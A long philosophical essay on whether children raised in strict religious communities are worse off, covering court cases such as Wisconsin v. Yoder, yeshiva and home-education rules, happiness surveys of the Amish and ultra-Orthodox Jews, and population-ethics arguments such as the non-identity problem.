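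Burtt is surely right that critical thought can grow inside a tradition. The way Talmud students argue, for example, shows that they have learned to reason. But skill in argument can't supply facts that nobody has told them. Her defence answers the charge that religious children can't think for themselves, but it does little to weaken their claim to true information.

William Galston, an American political theorist, questions the importance of autonomy. In "Two Concepts of Liberalism" (1995) and *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), he contrasts a liberalism that values the examined life with one that values diversity. Like Kukathas, he traces the second to Europe's religious conflicts and thinks a state takes sides if it makes everyone question inherited beliefs. For Galston, parents' freedom to live by their deepest convictions includes, within limits, the freedom to raise their children by them.

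The limits Galston sets are considerable. He expects the state to protect life and the development of basic capacities, and he thinks members must have a real chance to leave, which requires that they know about other ways of life, can assess them, are free of brainwashing and are able to live elsewhere. How often people can really leave is a separate question. A school that met all these conditions would satisfy most of what a moderate reader of Feinberg wants. The two would still disagree about whether a school should also encourage pupils to examine their faith. Galston's position is stronger, because a girl who knows what others believe and is able to join them can decide for herself how much examining to do.

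### The Amish before the Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court considered these questions in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, who belonged to Amish churches, each kept a child aged fourteen or fifteen at home after the eighth grade, and a county court fined each father five dollars.

The fathers accepted elementary school, since their children needed to read the Bible and deal with the neighbours, but they objected to high school. It emphasised competition and worldly success, and it took teenagers away from the farm and the church when they would be preparing for adult baptism. The fathers believed that sending their children to high school would endanger the children's salvation and their own. Expert witnesses testified that compulsory high school could harm the children psychologically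 and might eventually destroy the community.

The Supreme Court ruled for the parents. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that only an interest of the highest order could override a sincere religious claim of this kind. Wisconsin had not shown that one or two more years of formal schooling would achieve enough, given the practical training that Amish teenagers received at home. Burger emphasised the three centuries of Amish history and said that a merely philosophical rejection of modern society, like Thoreau's, would not have qualified. The decision therefore did not give parents a general right to end their children's schooling.

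Justice William Douglas joined the decision about Frieda Yoder's father but dissented about the other two fathers, because Frieda was the only one of the three children who had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her from high school. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and that the courts should hear from the children before letting their parents decide. The majority left open whether the children had a right to be heard, on the grounds that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents and nobody had shown that the children disagreed with them. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, says instead that the Court denied fifteen-year-old Barbara Miller this right.

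Hearing the children would be an improvement, but it might settle less than Douglas hoped. Bandman describes Martin Seiferth, a fourteen-year-old with a cleft palate and a harelip, whose father believed in mental healing and refused surgery. Martin agreed with his father, and in 1955 New York's highest court declined to order the operation, partly because the boy opposed it. A child's testimony is worth more when she has heard a fair account of the alternative from someone other than her parents. This is one reason the claim to true information comes before the claim to a choice.

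Surprisingly, Feinberg accepted the result in *Yoder*. He agreed with Justice Byron White, who thought that two more years of school made little difference to a child but might decide whether the sect survived. White added that he would have voted differently if the Amish had refused all schooling. Bandman finds Feinberg's position inconsistent with a right to an open future, since few people who leave school at fourteen are likely to go back and qualify for university. He would replace that right with a broader right to develop, which includes care and enlightenment as well as freedom.

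White's reasoning has another difficulty. He weighed the sect's survival against the schooling of particular children. If missing high school helps keep these children Amish but leaves them worse off than two more years of school would, their loss helps the sect survive. Amish parents would deny that the children lose anything. Their own argument appeals to the children's salvation, so in this respect it is less troubling than White's.

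### Storybooks in Maryland

For decades courts treated *Yoder* as a special case about an unusual community, but the Supreme Court applied it much more broadly in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). The school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its lessons for young children. The board at first let parents withdraw their children from those lessons, then ended that option. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued. The Court held, six to three, that they were entitled to a preliminary injunction. While the case continued, the board had to tell them in advance when it would use the books and excuse their children.

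Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that, under the general principle stated in *Yoder*, the government burdens parents' religious exercise when it offers public education only if they accept lessons that pose a very real threat of undermining the beliefs they want to pass on. He wrote that such a burden requires the strictest justification, even if the rule applies to every family alike. The majority thought the books went beyond telling pupils that some men marry men, and presented a moral view about it to children too young to question their teacher. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered for the dissenters that merely exposing children to ideas does not coerce anyone, and that meeting different kinds of people is a large part of public schools' purpose.

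The parents won no power over what other people's children read, and their own children may still hear about gay couples from a classmate at lunch. So for a child in a mixed public school, the decision has little effect on the claim to true information. The effect would be larger if courts applied the same principle to science, or to pupils with no other source of information. In December 2025 the Court set aside a ruling against Amish schools in New York that had refused to follow the state's vaccination law, and told the appeals court to reconsider it in light of *Mahmoud*. Vaccination concerns basic welfare, where religious exemptions are hardest to justify, and it also protects other people's children.

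### Yeshivas in New York and home education in England

New York has long required private schools to give instruction "substantially equivalent" to that of the local public schools. The dispute is about some Hasidic boys' schools, or yeshivas, which teach mostly religious texts in Yiddish and leave little time for English or mathematics. The New York Times reported in 2022 that more than a thousand pupils at one large yeshiva took state tests in reading and mathematics in 2019, and all of them failed. The community's defenders reply that the tests don't measure what the boys are good at, since years of close legal argument also train the mind.

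The state adopted detailed regulations in 2022, and the next year the city found that eighteen yeshivas fell short. New York's highest court rejected a challenge to the regulations in 2025, but shortly before that the legislature had given schools more ways to prove equivalence, including standardised tests, and had delayed full enforcement until the 2030s. A boy who was ten when the regulations appeared may well finish school before they have much effect there. The delay is hard to defend even on Galston's view, because someone in Brooklyn who can barely read English is not fit to live in most of the world outside his community.

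English law gives parents more freedom over method. The Education Act 1996 requires them to ensure a child receives an efficient, full-time education suitable to her age, ability and aptitude, "either by regular attendance at school or otherwise". Home educators need not follow the national curriculum or enter a child for examinations. If a council believes the education is unsuitable, it can ask for evidence and eventually order the child to attend school.

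In a 1985 High Court case about a strictly Orthodox Jewish school, Mr Justice Woolf held that a "suitable" education may mainly prepare a child for life in her own community, provided that it doesn't take away her option of adopting another way of life later. This test is very close to the moderate reading of Feinberg, and it gives Galston most of what he asks for. A Christian homeschool could teach Genesis every morning and still pass, but it would fail if its pupils couldn't manage outside their community.

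Councils have found the test hard to apply because, for a long time, parents who had never enrolled a child in a school did not have to tell anyone they were educating her at home. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, which the government introduced in December 2024, provided for compulsory registers of children not in school. Parents would need the council's consent to withdraw a child from school if she was under a child protection investigation. The bill also extended regulation to more full-time religious institutions, and strictly Orthodox Jewish groups opposed it because they feared for their yeshivas.

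A register mainly serves the claim to basic welfare, since a council can't protect a child it doesn't know about. It would do less for a child whose AI tutor taught her mathematics well but had instructions never to mention that people leave the community. To discover this omission, an inspector would have to ask her what she knew about life elsewhere, and her parents might object to the question.

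## Are members of religious communities worse off?

An inspector who asked the girl about life elsewhere might find that she knew very little and was perfectly happy. Whether she is worse off than she would be outside the community depends partly on what welfare is and partly on how people with her kind of upbringing fare. The participants in the original online exchange offered no evidence about how they fare, though a fair amount exists. Critics tend to cite poverty and missing schooling, while defenders cite how satisfied members are, so the two sides often don't address each other's points.

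### What each theory of welfare counts

Imagine Rivka, an ultra-Orthodox woman in Jerusalem with six children, a job as a bookkeeper and a husband who studies the Talmud all day. She sees her friends constantly, looks forward to every Sabbath, and believes the world is less than six thousand years old. The relevant comparison is with the life she would have had if a secular family in Tel Aviv had raised her.

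If welfare consists in pleasant experience, Rivka's mistake about the age of the world makes her worse off only if it makes her feel worse. The community's rules matter only through the boredom, fear, calm or joy they cause. A closed community is easiest to defend on this theory, but the theory is an unreliable basis for that defense because it also implies that Rivka would be better off in a more pleasant simulation.

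If welfare is getting what one wants, Rivka does well in many ways. She wants her children to marry within the community, and they do. But she also wants to serve God, and she can do that only if God exists. So nobody can fully apply this theory to Rivka without taking a view about her religion, although people often like the theory because it seems neutral between ways of life. Counting only her wants about her own conduct, such as keeping the commandments, would avoid this problem but leave out what she cares about most.

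Many philosophers prefer idealised preferences, meaning what Rivka would want if she were fully informed and had reflected carefully. It is hard to say what being fully informed would mean here. To know what a secular childhood is like from the inside, Rivka would need to have had one, and a woman who remembered both childhoods might not care about either the way Rivka cares about hers.

On a theory that lists several goods, the answer depends on which goods it lists. The Catholic legal philosopher John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), named seven basic goods, among them knowledge, friendship, play and religion. Secular philosophers usually leave out religion and often add autonomy, which is enough to change the answer to whether Rivka is worse off. Even people who agree on the list must weigh the goods against each other, and decide, for example, how much geology is worth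 as much as a friend who comes round at midnight when the baby is ill.

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), the philosopher L. W. Sumner argued that a person's welfare is her satisfaction with her life, provided that this satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Many people may find this view closest to their own. It implies that Rivka's contentment counts in full if it would survive her learning what she has missed and if nobody manipulated her into it.

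### Wanting what one was taught to want

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have unknowingly fitted to what they can get. The title comes from Aesop's fable about a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Writers on closed communities often use the term more broadly, for wanting only what one has been taught to expect. If Rivka doesn't miss foreign travel, for example, the only reason may be that nobody she grew up with ever went abroad. Amartya Sen thought that such adjustment made satisfaction a poor measure of welfare, since people in lasting hardship may learn to take pleasure in small mercies.

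But everybody adapts. An engineer who once hoped to be a concert pianist and now enjoys building bridges has done something sensible. His taste for a career came from his parents, just as Rivka's taste for a large family came from hers. Outsiders seem to raise the objection mainly against wants they don't share. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes described a similar problem for disabled people, who are told they have merely adapted when they say that their lives go well. If critics treat contentment as a sign of adaptation, nothing a contented person says can count as evidence against them.

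The idea can also make people sound more passive than they are. Uma Narayan's "Minds of Their Own" (2002) discusses the Pirzada women of Old Delhi, who belonged to a Sufi Muslim community, lived in seclusion and wore the veil. They disliked the discomfort and the limits on where they could go, but valued the standing that modesty gave them. Narayan thought they were striking a bargain with limited options, and that it was wrong to treat them as dupes.

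Serene Khader offers a more careful version in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). Roughly, she treats a preference as suspect only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. This at least makes the charge testable. If Rivka had her own income, a library card and a flat to move to, and still preferred her life, critics could hardly say that she preferred it for lack of anything else. So contentment is weaker evidence in a community that conceals the alternatives than in one that doesn't, because nobody has tested whether it would last if people knew about them.

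### Surveys of the Amish

The best-known attempt to measure happiness in such communities is a 2005 study by the psychologists Robert Biswas-Diener, Joar Vittersø and Ed Diener. They questioned 358 people from the Amish in the United States, the Maasai in Kenya and the Inughuit of northern Greenland. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Biswas-Diener et al. (2005)*, the Amish filled in written questionnaires at home, while Maasai interviewers from another region questioned the Maasai participants aloud. The researchers also contacted the Inughuit at random moments to ask how they felt. If welfare is pleasure, this last method comes closest to measuring it.

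The three groups were positive on average on all 54 scales, and 84 per cent of the respondents scored above neutral. But the Amish rated their lives as a whole only 4.4 out of 7, while the Maasai rated theirs 5.4. Biswas-Diener later compared the Amish figure with answers from college students in 31 countries and reported that only the Kenyan students scored lower.

Slate Star Codex's *Are The Amish Unhappy?* (2018), a blog post, gives several reasons to distrust that comparison. The Amish respondents were 44 on average, and students tend to be happier than people of that age. The Amish also rated their lives as a whole lower than any single part of them, including their love lives (6.1) and their health (5.7), whereas people in modern societies tend to do the reverse. Biswas-Diener guessed that people who regard pride as a sin are reluctant to give themselves high marks. Another paper, by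 Diener and Martin Seligman, put the Pennsylvania Amish at 5.8, the same as the richest Americans, but Slate Star Codex could find no published source for the figure. Because this small body of research can make the Amish look either as happy as the richest Americans or less happy than almost anyone, it can't settle whether they are worse off than their neighbours.

### Religious upbringing and homeschooling

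Larger studies follow children into adulthood. Chen and VanderWeele (2018), in *Associations of Religious Upbringing With Subsequent Health and Well-Being*, used data on 5,681 to 7,458 children of American nurses, depending on the outcome. The children were nearly fifteen on average at the start, and researchers followed them for eight to fourteen years. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Chen and VanderWeele controlled for the mothers' health, the family's social position, and any history of substance abuse or depressive symptoms.

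Aleteia's *Study finds religious upbringing linked with healthier happier young adulthood* (2018) reports that people who regularly attended religious services growing up were 18 per cent more likely than others to report high happiness in their twenties. They were also less likely to smoke, use illegal drugs or have symptoms of depression. The 18 per cent is relative, so if 30 in every 100 of the others reported high happiness, about 35 in every 100 attenders would. That is a worthwhile difference, but most of these teenagers went to ordinary public schools, so their results can't show what happens to children who rarely meet anyone outside the congregation.

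Homeschooled children are closer to the case in the original exchange. *School types in adolescence and subsequent health and well-being in young adulthood* (Chen, Hinton and VanderWeele, 2021) compared types of school among 12,288 children of nurses, with an average age of fourteen and a half. Most outcomes came from questionnaires about eleven years later. At the start, 86 per cent of the homeschooled children attended religious services every week, against 53 per cent of those at public schools. The researchers adjusted for this difference, family income and the child's earlier health, so the comparison is between children with similar churchgoing.

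As adults, the homeschooled were about as satisfied with their lives as people who had gone to public schools. The estimated gap was 0.03 standard deviations, and the data were consistent with anything from a small disadvantage to a modest advantage. The homeschooled volunteered more, by a third of a standard deviation, which would put a typical homeschooled adult above about 63 per cent of those from public schools if the scores followed a bell curve. They were also more forgiving, by nearly as much. But they were 23 per cent less likely to have a college degree. They may also have had a higher risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, though the estimate ranged from no difference to three times the risk and was not statistically significant after correction for testing thirty outcomes.

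So someone who equates welfare with satisfaction would judge the two upbringings almost equally good, while someone who values knowledge and good character would see a loss in one and a gain in the other. Only 187 participants reported being homeschooled, and all had mothers who had trained as nurses and may have taught biology well. The researchers also could not distinguish strict religious homeschools from relaxed secular ones, so they may have averaged together very different childhoods.

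Volunteering is also weaker evidence of a happy childhood than it seems. The Global Flourishing Study surveys adults in 22 countries, and *Identifying childhood correlates of adult purpose and meaning across 22 countries* uses data from 202,898 of them. The study's first overview, *The Global Flourishing Study*, reports that people who were abused as children volunteered and gave more as adults, though they showed less love and care for others. Abuse is still bad for children, so adults who help strangers did not necessarily have happy childhoods. Some may help because they know what it is like to need help.

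The same survey gives clearer evidence that religious habits last. *Childhood experiences and adult prayer or meditation in 22 countries* found that, across all the countries combined, people who attended services as children were more likely to pray or meditate as adults. Devout parents will count that as a great benefit, but it is not separate evidence that their children are happier. The study relied on adults' memories of childhood, and the researchers warn that other factors may explain part of the link.

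Smaller studies give mixed results. *Spirituality, Religious Attendance and Health Complaints in Czech Adolescents* found no link between attending services and health among 4,182 adolescents. Those who attended without being spiritual had more than twice the odds of frequent stomach aches, and their general health was worse. *Participation in Church or Religious Groups and its Association with Health* (Michaelson, Robinson and Pickett, 2013) found that children in Canada who belonged to religious groups took fewer risks and helped others more, but did worse on measures of how they felt inside. *Linking Multi-Dimensional Religiosity in Childhood and Later Adulthood* (Hamm, Zimmer and Ofstedal, 2024), a study of 1,649 older Americans, found better psychological health in people who had been strongly religious throughout their lives. The links between religiosity and health in general were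 weaker in data that followed people over time than in comparisons at a single moment, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit is not caused by religion.

The Czech result is the most worrying for a closed community. Children who go to church only because they have to may gain nothing from it, even if believers gain a good deal, and a strict community is likely to contain both.

### Ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel

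Israel has much better data on a strict community than any other country discussed here, because the ultra-Orthodox, or Haredim, make up about a seventh of its population and official surveys include them. Most of the figures below come from the Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation that compiles government statistics. Its *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2022* (Malach and Cahaner, 2022) gives the figures on English and on feelings, and the 2025 edition (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) gives those on money and examinations.

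| Measure | Ultra-Orthodox | Other Jews |
|---|---|---|
| Families in poverty, 2023 | 33% | 14% |
| Average gross household income per month, 2022 | 14,816 shekels | 24,466 shekels |
| Pupils gaining a school-leaving certificate, 2022–23 | 16% | 86% (state and state-religious schools) |
| Adults who say they know English, 2021 | 37% | 68% |
| Adults giving their lives the highest satisfaction score, 2021 | 61% | 24% |
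| Adults who ever feel lonely, 2021 | 18% | 32% |
| Adults who ever feel depressed, 2021 | 29% | 45% |

The ultra-Orthodox have less money and less secular schooling than secular Jews in Israel, yet they are far more satisfied with life, and the gap is not limited to one year. In the official survey for 2012, 66 per cent of them said they were "very satisfied" with life, against 30 per cent of secular Jews, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Survey 86 percent of Israelis satisfied with life*. Anyone who presumes that Rivka is worse off than a secular Israeli has to explain these figures.

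One explanation is that people answer by the standards of their own group. About a quarter of both ultra-Orthodox and other Jews say they are satisfied with their economic situation, though poverty is more than twice as common among the ultra-Orthodox. JNS's *Why are the ultra-Orthodox the happiest group in Israel?* likewise reports that very few ultra-Orthodox respondents to a 2022 poll felt poor, and attributes this to community and different aspirations. But different aspirations aren't necessarily a mistake, since a family that does not want a car loses little by not having one. The income figures may also exaggerate hardship. The gap in food insecurity is much smaller than the gap in poverty, with 25 per cent of ultra-Orthodox households lacking secure access to food, against 19 per cent of other Jewish households. Thrift, cheap shops and neighbours' help presumably explain some of the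 difference.

Questions about satisfaction can also miss suffering. Ynet's *The mental toll of war on Israelis* reports that 91.1 per cent of Israeli adults were satisfied with their lives in 2024, during the war, about the same share as the year before, although depression and stress had risen. The ultra-Orthodox also report less loneliness and depression, which is reassuring, but they may have more reason than others to hide such problems. Where families arrange introductions, word of one daughter's depression can spoil her sisters' chances of marrying well.

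Even so, it would be odd to explain away the whole gap, because the same groups differ in behaviour as well as in answers. Forty per cent of the ultra-Orthodox volunteer, compared with 23 per cent of other Jews, and 89 per cent of ultra-Orthodox adults make large donations to the community, compared with 61 per cent of other Jewish adults. Many ultra-Orthodox people are probably better off than they would be as typical secular Israelis today on any theory that gives weight to friendship or contentment, but many, especially the men, are probably worse off on a theory that gives most weight to secular knowledge or a wide choice of careers.

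### People the averages leave out

Suppose a community raises a hundred children. Ten are miserable, rating their lives at 3 out of 10, and leave. The other ninety rate theirs at 8. A survey of current members would find an average of 8, but the average for everyone the community raised is 7.5. If the ten now call themselves secular, they also lower the average for outsiders, which makes the community look even better by comparison. How many people actually leave is a separate question, but even a small number matters if their lives go very badly.

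Studies of former members fill part of this gap. For *Becoming Un-Orthodox* (2014), the sociologist Lynn Davidman, who had left Orthodox Judaism herself, interviewed forty people who had left Hasidic communities. Many described fear and guilt at breaking rules that had governed how they ate and dressed since infancy. Such interviews are good evidence of what leaving is like, but not of how common these experiences are, because people who left quietly and happily may have less reason to talk to a sociologist.

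A leaver's unhappiness is also hard to interpret. If a young man is lonely two years after leaving, his upbringing may have prepared him badly, his parents may have stopped speaking to him, or life outside may be lonelier than life in the community. These explanations have different implications, since the second, for example, would be a reason to object to shunning but not to Talmud lessons.

Other unhappy people never leave, and surveys count them as members. The anthropologist Ayala Fader spent years with ultra-Orthodox New Yorkers who had lost their faith but kept up appearances, often because they did not want to lose their children. In *Hidden Heretics* (2020) she describes people who prayed in public and read forbidden blogs at night. People who hide their doubts from their spouses may also hide them from government interviewers.

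Averages also hide differences among people who are content to be members. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, stress that employment, education and family size vary a lot between the sexes and between the main ultra-Orthodox streams. In 2022–23, 77 per cent of ultra-Orthodox girls took at least one school-leaving examination, compared with 16 per cent of boys. Even a low rate of loneliness can mean many lonely people. If 18 per cent of ultra-Orthodox adults in Israel still feel lonely at least sometimes, that is more than 100,000 people.

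The official satisfaction survey covers only people aged twenty and over, but 57 per cent of the ultra-Orthodox are younger than that. It therefore doesn't measure how children feel, and the objection in the original exchange was mainly about children.

### Comparison with a far richer world

A more serious limit of all these studies is that they compare members of religious communities with outsiders today, whereas the question is whether members would be worse off than outsiders in a far richer world. Rivka may well be happier than a secular woman who worries about rent and has few friends nearby, but she might not be happier than one who never needs to work, has as much time for friends as she likes, and can expect to live for a thousand years.

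The very rich are the closest we have today to people living in abundance. In the research that Slate Star Codex discusses, the richest Americans rated their lives at 5.8 out of 7, slightly above the highest average among the countries surveyed. Even if wealth adds little to a comfortable life today, future abundance could add more, because billionaires still grow old and cannot buy centuries of extra life. Survey scales could also hide a large improvement. Most ultra-Orthodox Israelis already give the highest score available, so they could not report a better life if they had one, and someone who had known a much better life might rate today's best one a 4.

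Abundance would also change life inside the communities. It would end the poverty in the Israeli figures, but it might shrink some of the benefits too. A neighbour who brings soup to a sick woman does less for her if a machine would have brought better soup, though she may still be glad of the company. The purpose believers find in serving God is more secure, because it never depended on anybody being poor. The main remaining losses would be a lack of knowledge, a narrow choice of lives and, where a community rejects life extension, an early death.

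It is unclear whether people could then have the benefits without the restrictions. People seem able to belong to a group without being kept ignorant of the alternatives. In the Canadian study, children who played sports did better than average on the same measures of inner feeling on which children in religious groups did worse, and sports teams don't stop their players from reading about other sports. A choir or an open congregation can also give people friends and a sense of purpose.

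There is a good argument that costly demands can benefit a community's members. "Why Strict Churches Are Strong" (1994), by the economist Laurence Iannaccone, argues that such demands keep out people who would enjoy a congregation's warmth without contributing to it. Those who remain are more committed, so everyone gets more from belonging. A related 2003 study by Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler of 83 American communes, mostly from the nineteenth century, found that religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more of their members, but secular communes did not. The Israeli survey of 2012 fits this pattern. Only 41 per cent of religious Jews who were not ultra-Orthodox were very satisfied with life, so most of the gap between ultra-Orthodox and secular Jews remains when the ultra-Orthodox are compared with other religious Jews instead.

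But Iannaccone's argument supports strict rules much better than it supports hiding other ways of life from children by keeping them from learning English or hearing about evolution. A person can keep the Sabbath, dress plainly and give away a tenth of her income while knowing exactly how other people live, and these practices show more commitment if she does know.

Evidence from Israel may soon show whether learning secular subjects makes ultra-Orthodox children less content or less attached to their families and faith. A growing number attend state-supervised religious schools, which teach these subjects alongside the Torah. Regev and Miletzky count 23,918 primary pupils in this system in 2026, up from 1,322 in 2014 but still under 8 per cent of ultra-Orthodox primary pupils. Parents who choose these schools may differ from those who don't, which would normally make it hard to isolate the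 effect of the schooling. However, many schools seem to have joined for the steadier funding rather than because their beliefs changed, so researchers could take children who were already at a school when it joined and compare them with their older brothers and sisters. If the younger children grow up just as content and just as attached to their families and faith, the elders of other schools could no longer cite these harms as a reason for leaving out English and mathematics.

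## Worse off than what? Comparisons and people who would not otherwise exist

Even with perfect evidence about members' lives, we can't say that they are worse off until we choose a baseline. Leah, for example, is forty and was a small child in a strict farming settlement when the great change came. On some scale of lifetime welfare, her life there is worth 60. Without the change, it would have been worth 50. Outsiders' lives are worth 100. Leah could leave tomorrow and have any house or doctor she liked, but she speaks the outsiders' language badly and would rarely see her family, so her life as a whole would be worth only 55 if she left.

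Leah is better off than she would have been without the change. She has the best life now available to her, but she is much worse off than outsiders. Her newborn daughter had no life before the change, so that baseline doesn't apply to her. But a different upbringing could still give the daughter a life worth 100, and if she grows up like her mother, her life will be worth 60.

The case for an opt-out compares people's lives with life before the change, while the objection to homeschools compares them with either the best upbringing now available or the lives outsiders have. Those last two baselines are the same for the baby but not for Leah. Nobody can now give her an outsider's life, so a critic who tells her to leave because outsiders are at 100 is using the wrong baseline.

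*Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, a book chapter on harm, describes a careless pharmacist who supplies only part of the dose that a sick child needs. The child gets better, but less than she would have on the full dose, and the chapter counts that shortfall as a harm. An opt-out that keeps everyone above their old level could leave a child in the same position.

But a shortfall doesn't always mean that someone else did harm. If a friend buys Manuel a drum and then decides to keep it, he is worse off than if she had given it to him, but it would be odd to blame her. According to the chapter, people are responsible for a harm only if they caused it or had a duty to prevent it. The gap between Leah and outsiders therefore doesn't show that outsiders have harmed her. Her daughter's case is different, because parents have duties to their children.

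### The non-identity problem

The remaining baseline is never existing, which matters because most of a future community's members would not have existed without the community. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit illustrates the non-identity problem with a fourteen-year-old girl who has a child and gives him a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm, and this boy would never have been born. So her choice is not worse for him as long as his life is worth living, even though it is natural to tell her that waiting would be better for her child.

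Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* starts from the same fact, that tiny differences in the conditions of conception change who will exist. He called this the "precariousness" of existence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains. In 1974, for example, a miners' strike made British television close down an hour early, and Parfit remarks that this affected the timing of thousands of conceptions.

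Suppose that a government in 2100 lets a sect found a settlement, and that 1,000 people live there in 2300. If the government had refused, the founders would have lived elsewhere, met other people and had children at other times, so almost none of the 1,000 would have been born. If their lives are worth living, the settlement's existence has not made any of them worse off, and therefore has not made any of them worse off as a means.

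Some philosophers question whether the settlement should be credited with any particular child's existence, since before the government decided, she was very unlikely to exist whichever way the decision went. That is a fair point about what anyone could have predicted, but if the government had decided otherwise, she would almost certainly not have existed.

The argument also doesn't cover people who were already alive or conceived at the time of the decision. With current lifespans, everyone in that group dies within about a century. If people can live for a thousand years, some of the founders could still be living there in the year 3000, and the settlement's survival could leave them worse off for all that time.

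The problem is easy to miss in ordinary language. A critic might say that the community's children would be better off today if it had opened its schools a century ago. This could be true in the sense that the children it would now have would lead better lives. But they would be different children, and none of the actual children has lost anything because of the old decision.

### Four possible populations

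The example below has 10,000 outsiders at welfare 100 in every option. The figure of 60 for community members is based on the assumption that their critics are right. A believer who thinks knowing God is most of what makes a life go well might put the figure at 140, which would reverse several of the verdicts.

| Option | People added | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No one | 1,000,000 | 100 |
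| B | A community of 1,000 at 60 | 1,060,000 | About 96.4 |
| C | 1,000 different people at 100 | 1,100,000 | 100 |
| D | The same 1,000 people as in B, at 100 | 1,100,000 | 100 |

The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare. It puts C and D first, then B, then A, so it favours adding the community if the only alternative is adding no one. It may strongly favour strict communities that have large families. If this community doubled every twenty years, it would have 32,000 members after a century and add 1,920,000 to the total, nearly twice what the outsiders contribute.

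Under the total view, parents may have to sacrifice a great deal. Roberts, in *A New Way of Doing the Best That We Can*, describes a mother whose health will suffer if she has a second child. Without him, the three members of the family are at 5 each. With him, she falls to 3 and he has 5. The total rises from 15 to 18, so under the total view she should have him. The view also ranks two million people at welfare 1, whose lives are barely worth living, above all four options in the table. Parfit called results of this kind the Repugnant Conclusion.

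On the average view, A, C and D are equally good and B is worst. But this makes the case against the community depend on how well outsiders are doing. If the outsiders' level rose to 200, adding 1,000 people at 100 would make the outcome worse, even though those people's lives would be no different.

Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before summing, so a life counts in favour of an outcome only if its welfare is above that level. If the critical level is 50, adding the community raises the value of the outcome by 10,000. If the level is 70, it lowers the value by 10,000. The dispute about B then depends on a number that nobody knows how to set. A high critical level also has an ugly consequence, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the sadistic conclusion. With the level at 70, adding 100 people at minus 20, whose lives are worse than nothing,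 lowers the value by only 9,000. It would therefore be better to add them than to add 1,000 community members with lives well worth living.

Person-affecting views start from the idea that something is bad only if it is bad for someone. As the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, people should favour "making people happy" but be neutral about "making happy people". On a strict version, B is not worse than A, because it is worse for no one. B is not worse than C either, because the 1,000 people in B would not exist in C. But B is worse than D, where the same 1,000 people have much better lives.

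These verdicts are hard to combine. If neutrality means that adding people leaves an outcome exactly as good as before, then A and B are equally good, and so are A and D. B and D must then be equally good too, which is absurd, because D is better for 1,000 people and worse for nobody. John Broome rejected this kind of neutrality for essentially this reason. A defender can say instead that A and B are not comparable, but then they can't rank the two options that people most want to compare.

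Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) shows that a weaker version, on which an outcome is worse in one way if it is worse for people, can rank outcomes in a circle. In the first outcome, Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80. In the second, Tom lives to 80 and Harry to 60. In the third, Harry lives to 80 and Dick to 60. The first is worse than the second for Tom and better for no one. The second is likewise worse than the third for Harry, and the third is worse than the first for Dick. Parfit thinks the three outcomes are obviously equally good, since each contains one life of 60 years and one of 80.

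B and D are the only pair for which the same option is better on all four views. The views differ on whether the community should exist, but they all imply that, if the same people will exist either way, it is better for them to have better lives.

A case from Parfit helps explain the difference between C and D. Two medical programmes would each prevent a handicap in 1,000 children a year, but there is money for only one. The first treats women who are already pregnant, so the same children are born without the handicap. The second advises women to delay conception for two months, so different children are born. Parfit was inclined to think the programmes equally worthwhile. Others give more weight to the first, because cancelling it would be worse for particular children. The equivalent choice for outsiders is between improving the schooling of the settlement's children and persuading couples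 to move out before they have any. Parfit's judgement is harder to apply here because he stipulated that both programmes had the same effects on parents, and a devout couple would regard leaving their church as a greater sacrifice than waiting two months to conceive.

### Mere addition

In *Future generations*, Parfit (1982) used the term "mere addition" for adding a group of people with worthwhile lives, without affecting anyone else and without injustice. Moving from A to B looks like mere addition, at least if nobody has wronged the community's members. It seems hard to say that B is worse than A, since the outsiders are unaffected and the extra people are glad to be alive.

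In a further option, all 11,000 people are at 97. Compared with B, the outsiders lose 30,000 units of welfare in total, but the community's members gain 37,000, and the inequality disappears. Most people would call this better than B. So if B is not worse than A, this option does not seem worse than A, which has 10,000 people at 100. We can repeat these two steps, adding another group with lower welfare and then levelling, with everyone ending slightly lower each time. After enough rounds there is a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, even though no round seemed to make things worse.

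Philosophers disagree about which step of the argument to reject. For closed communities, the argument is a reason to be careful about what we infer from "not worse". Someone who allows the settlement because it harms nobody need not think that the world needs more such settlements, or that its members should stay at 60 once they exist.

### Once a child exists

The non-identity problem is a defense of letting a community continue, but not of what adults do to a child who already exists. Parfit's clearest case of an ordinary wrong is Ruth, who is pregnant and refuses a painless treatment, so her child will die at forty instead of living to eighty. The child exists whichever she chooses, and refusing is much worse for him. Parents in the hopeful future who refuse treatment for a ten-year-old, or commit her to dying at eighty when she could live for centuries, are in Ruth's position if a longer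 life would be good for her.

Schooling works the same way. When a girl is five, her parents decide whether she will learn the outsiders' language. She will be the same person either way, so if not learning it leaves her with a life of 60 when she could have had 100, the decision makes her worse off by 40. A year later they decide which books she may read, and when she is fourteen they decide whether she stays in school.

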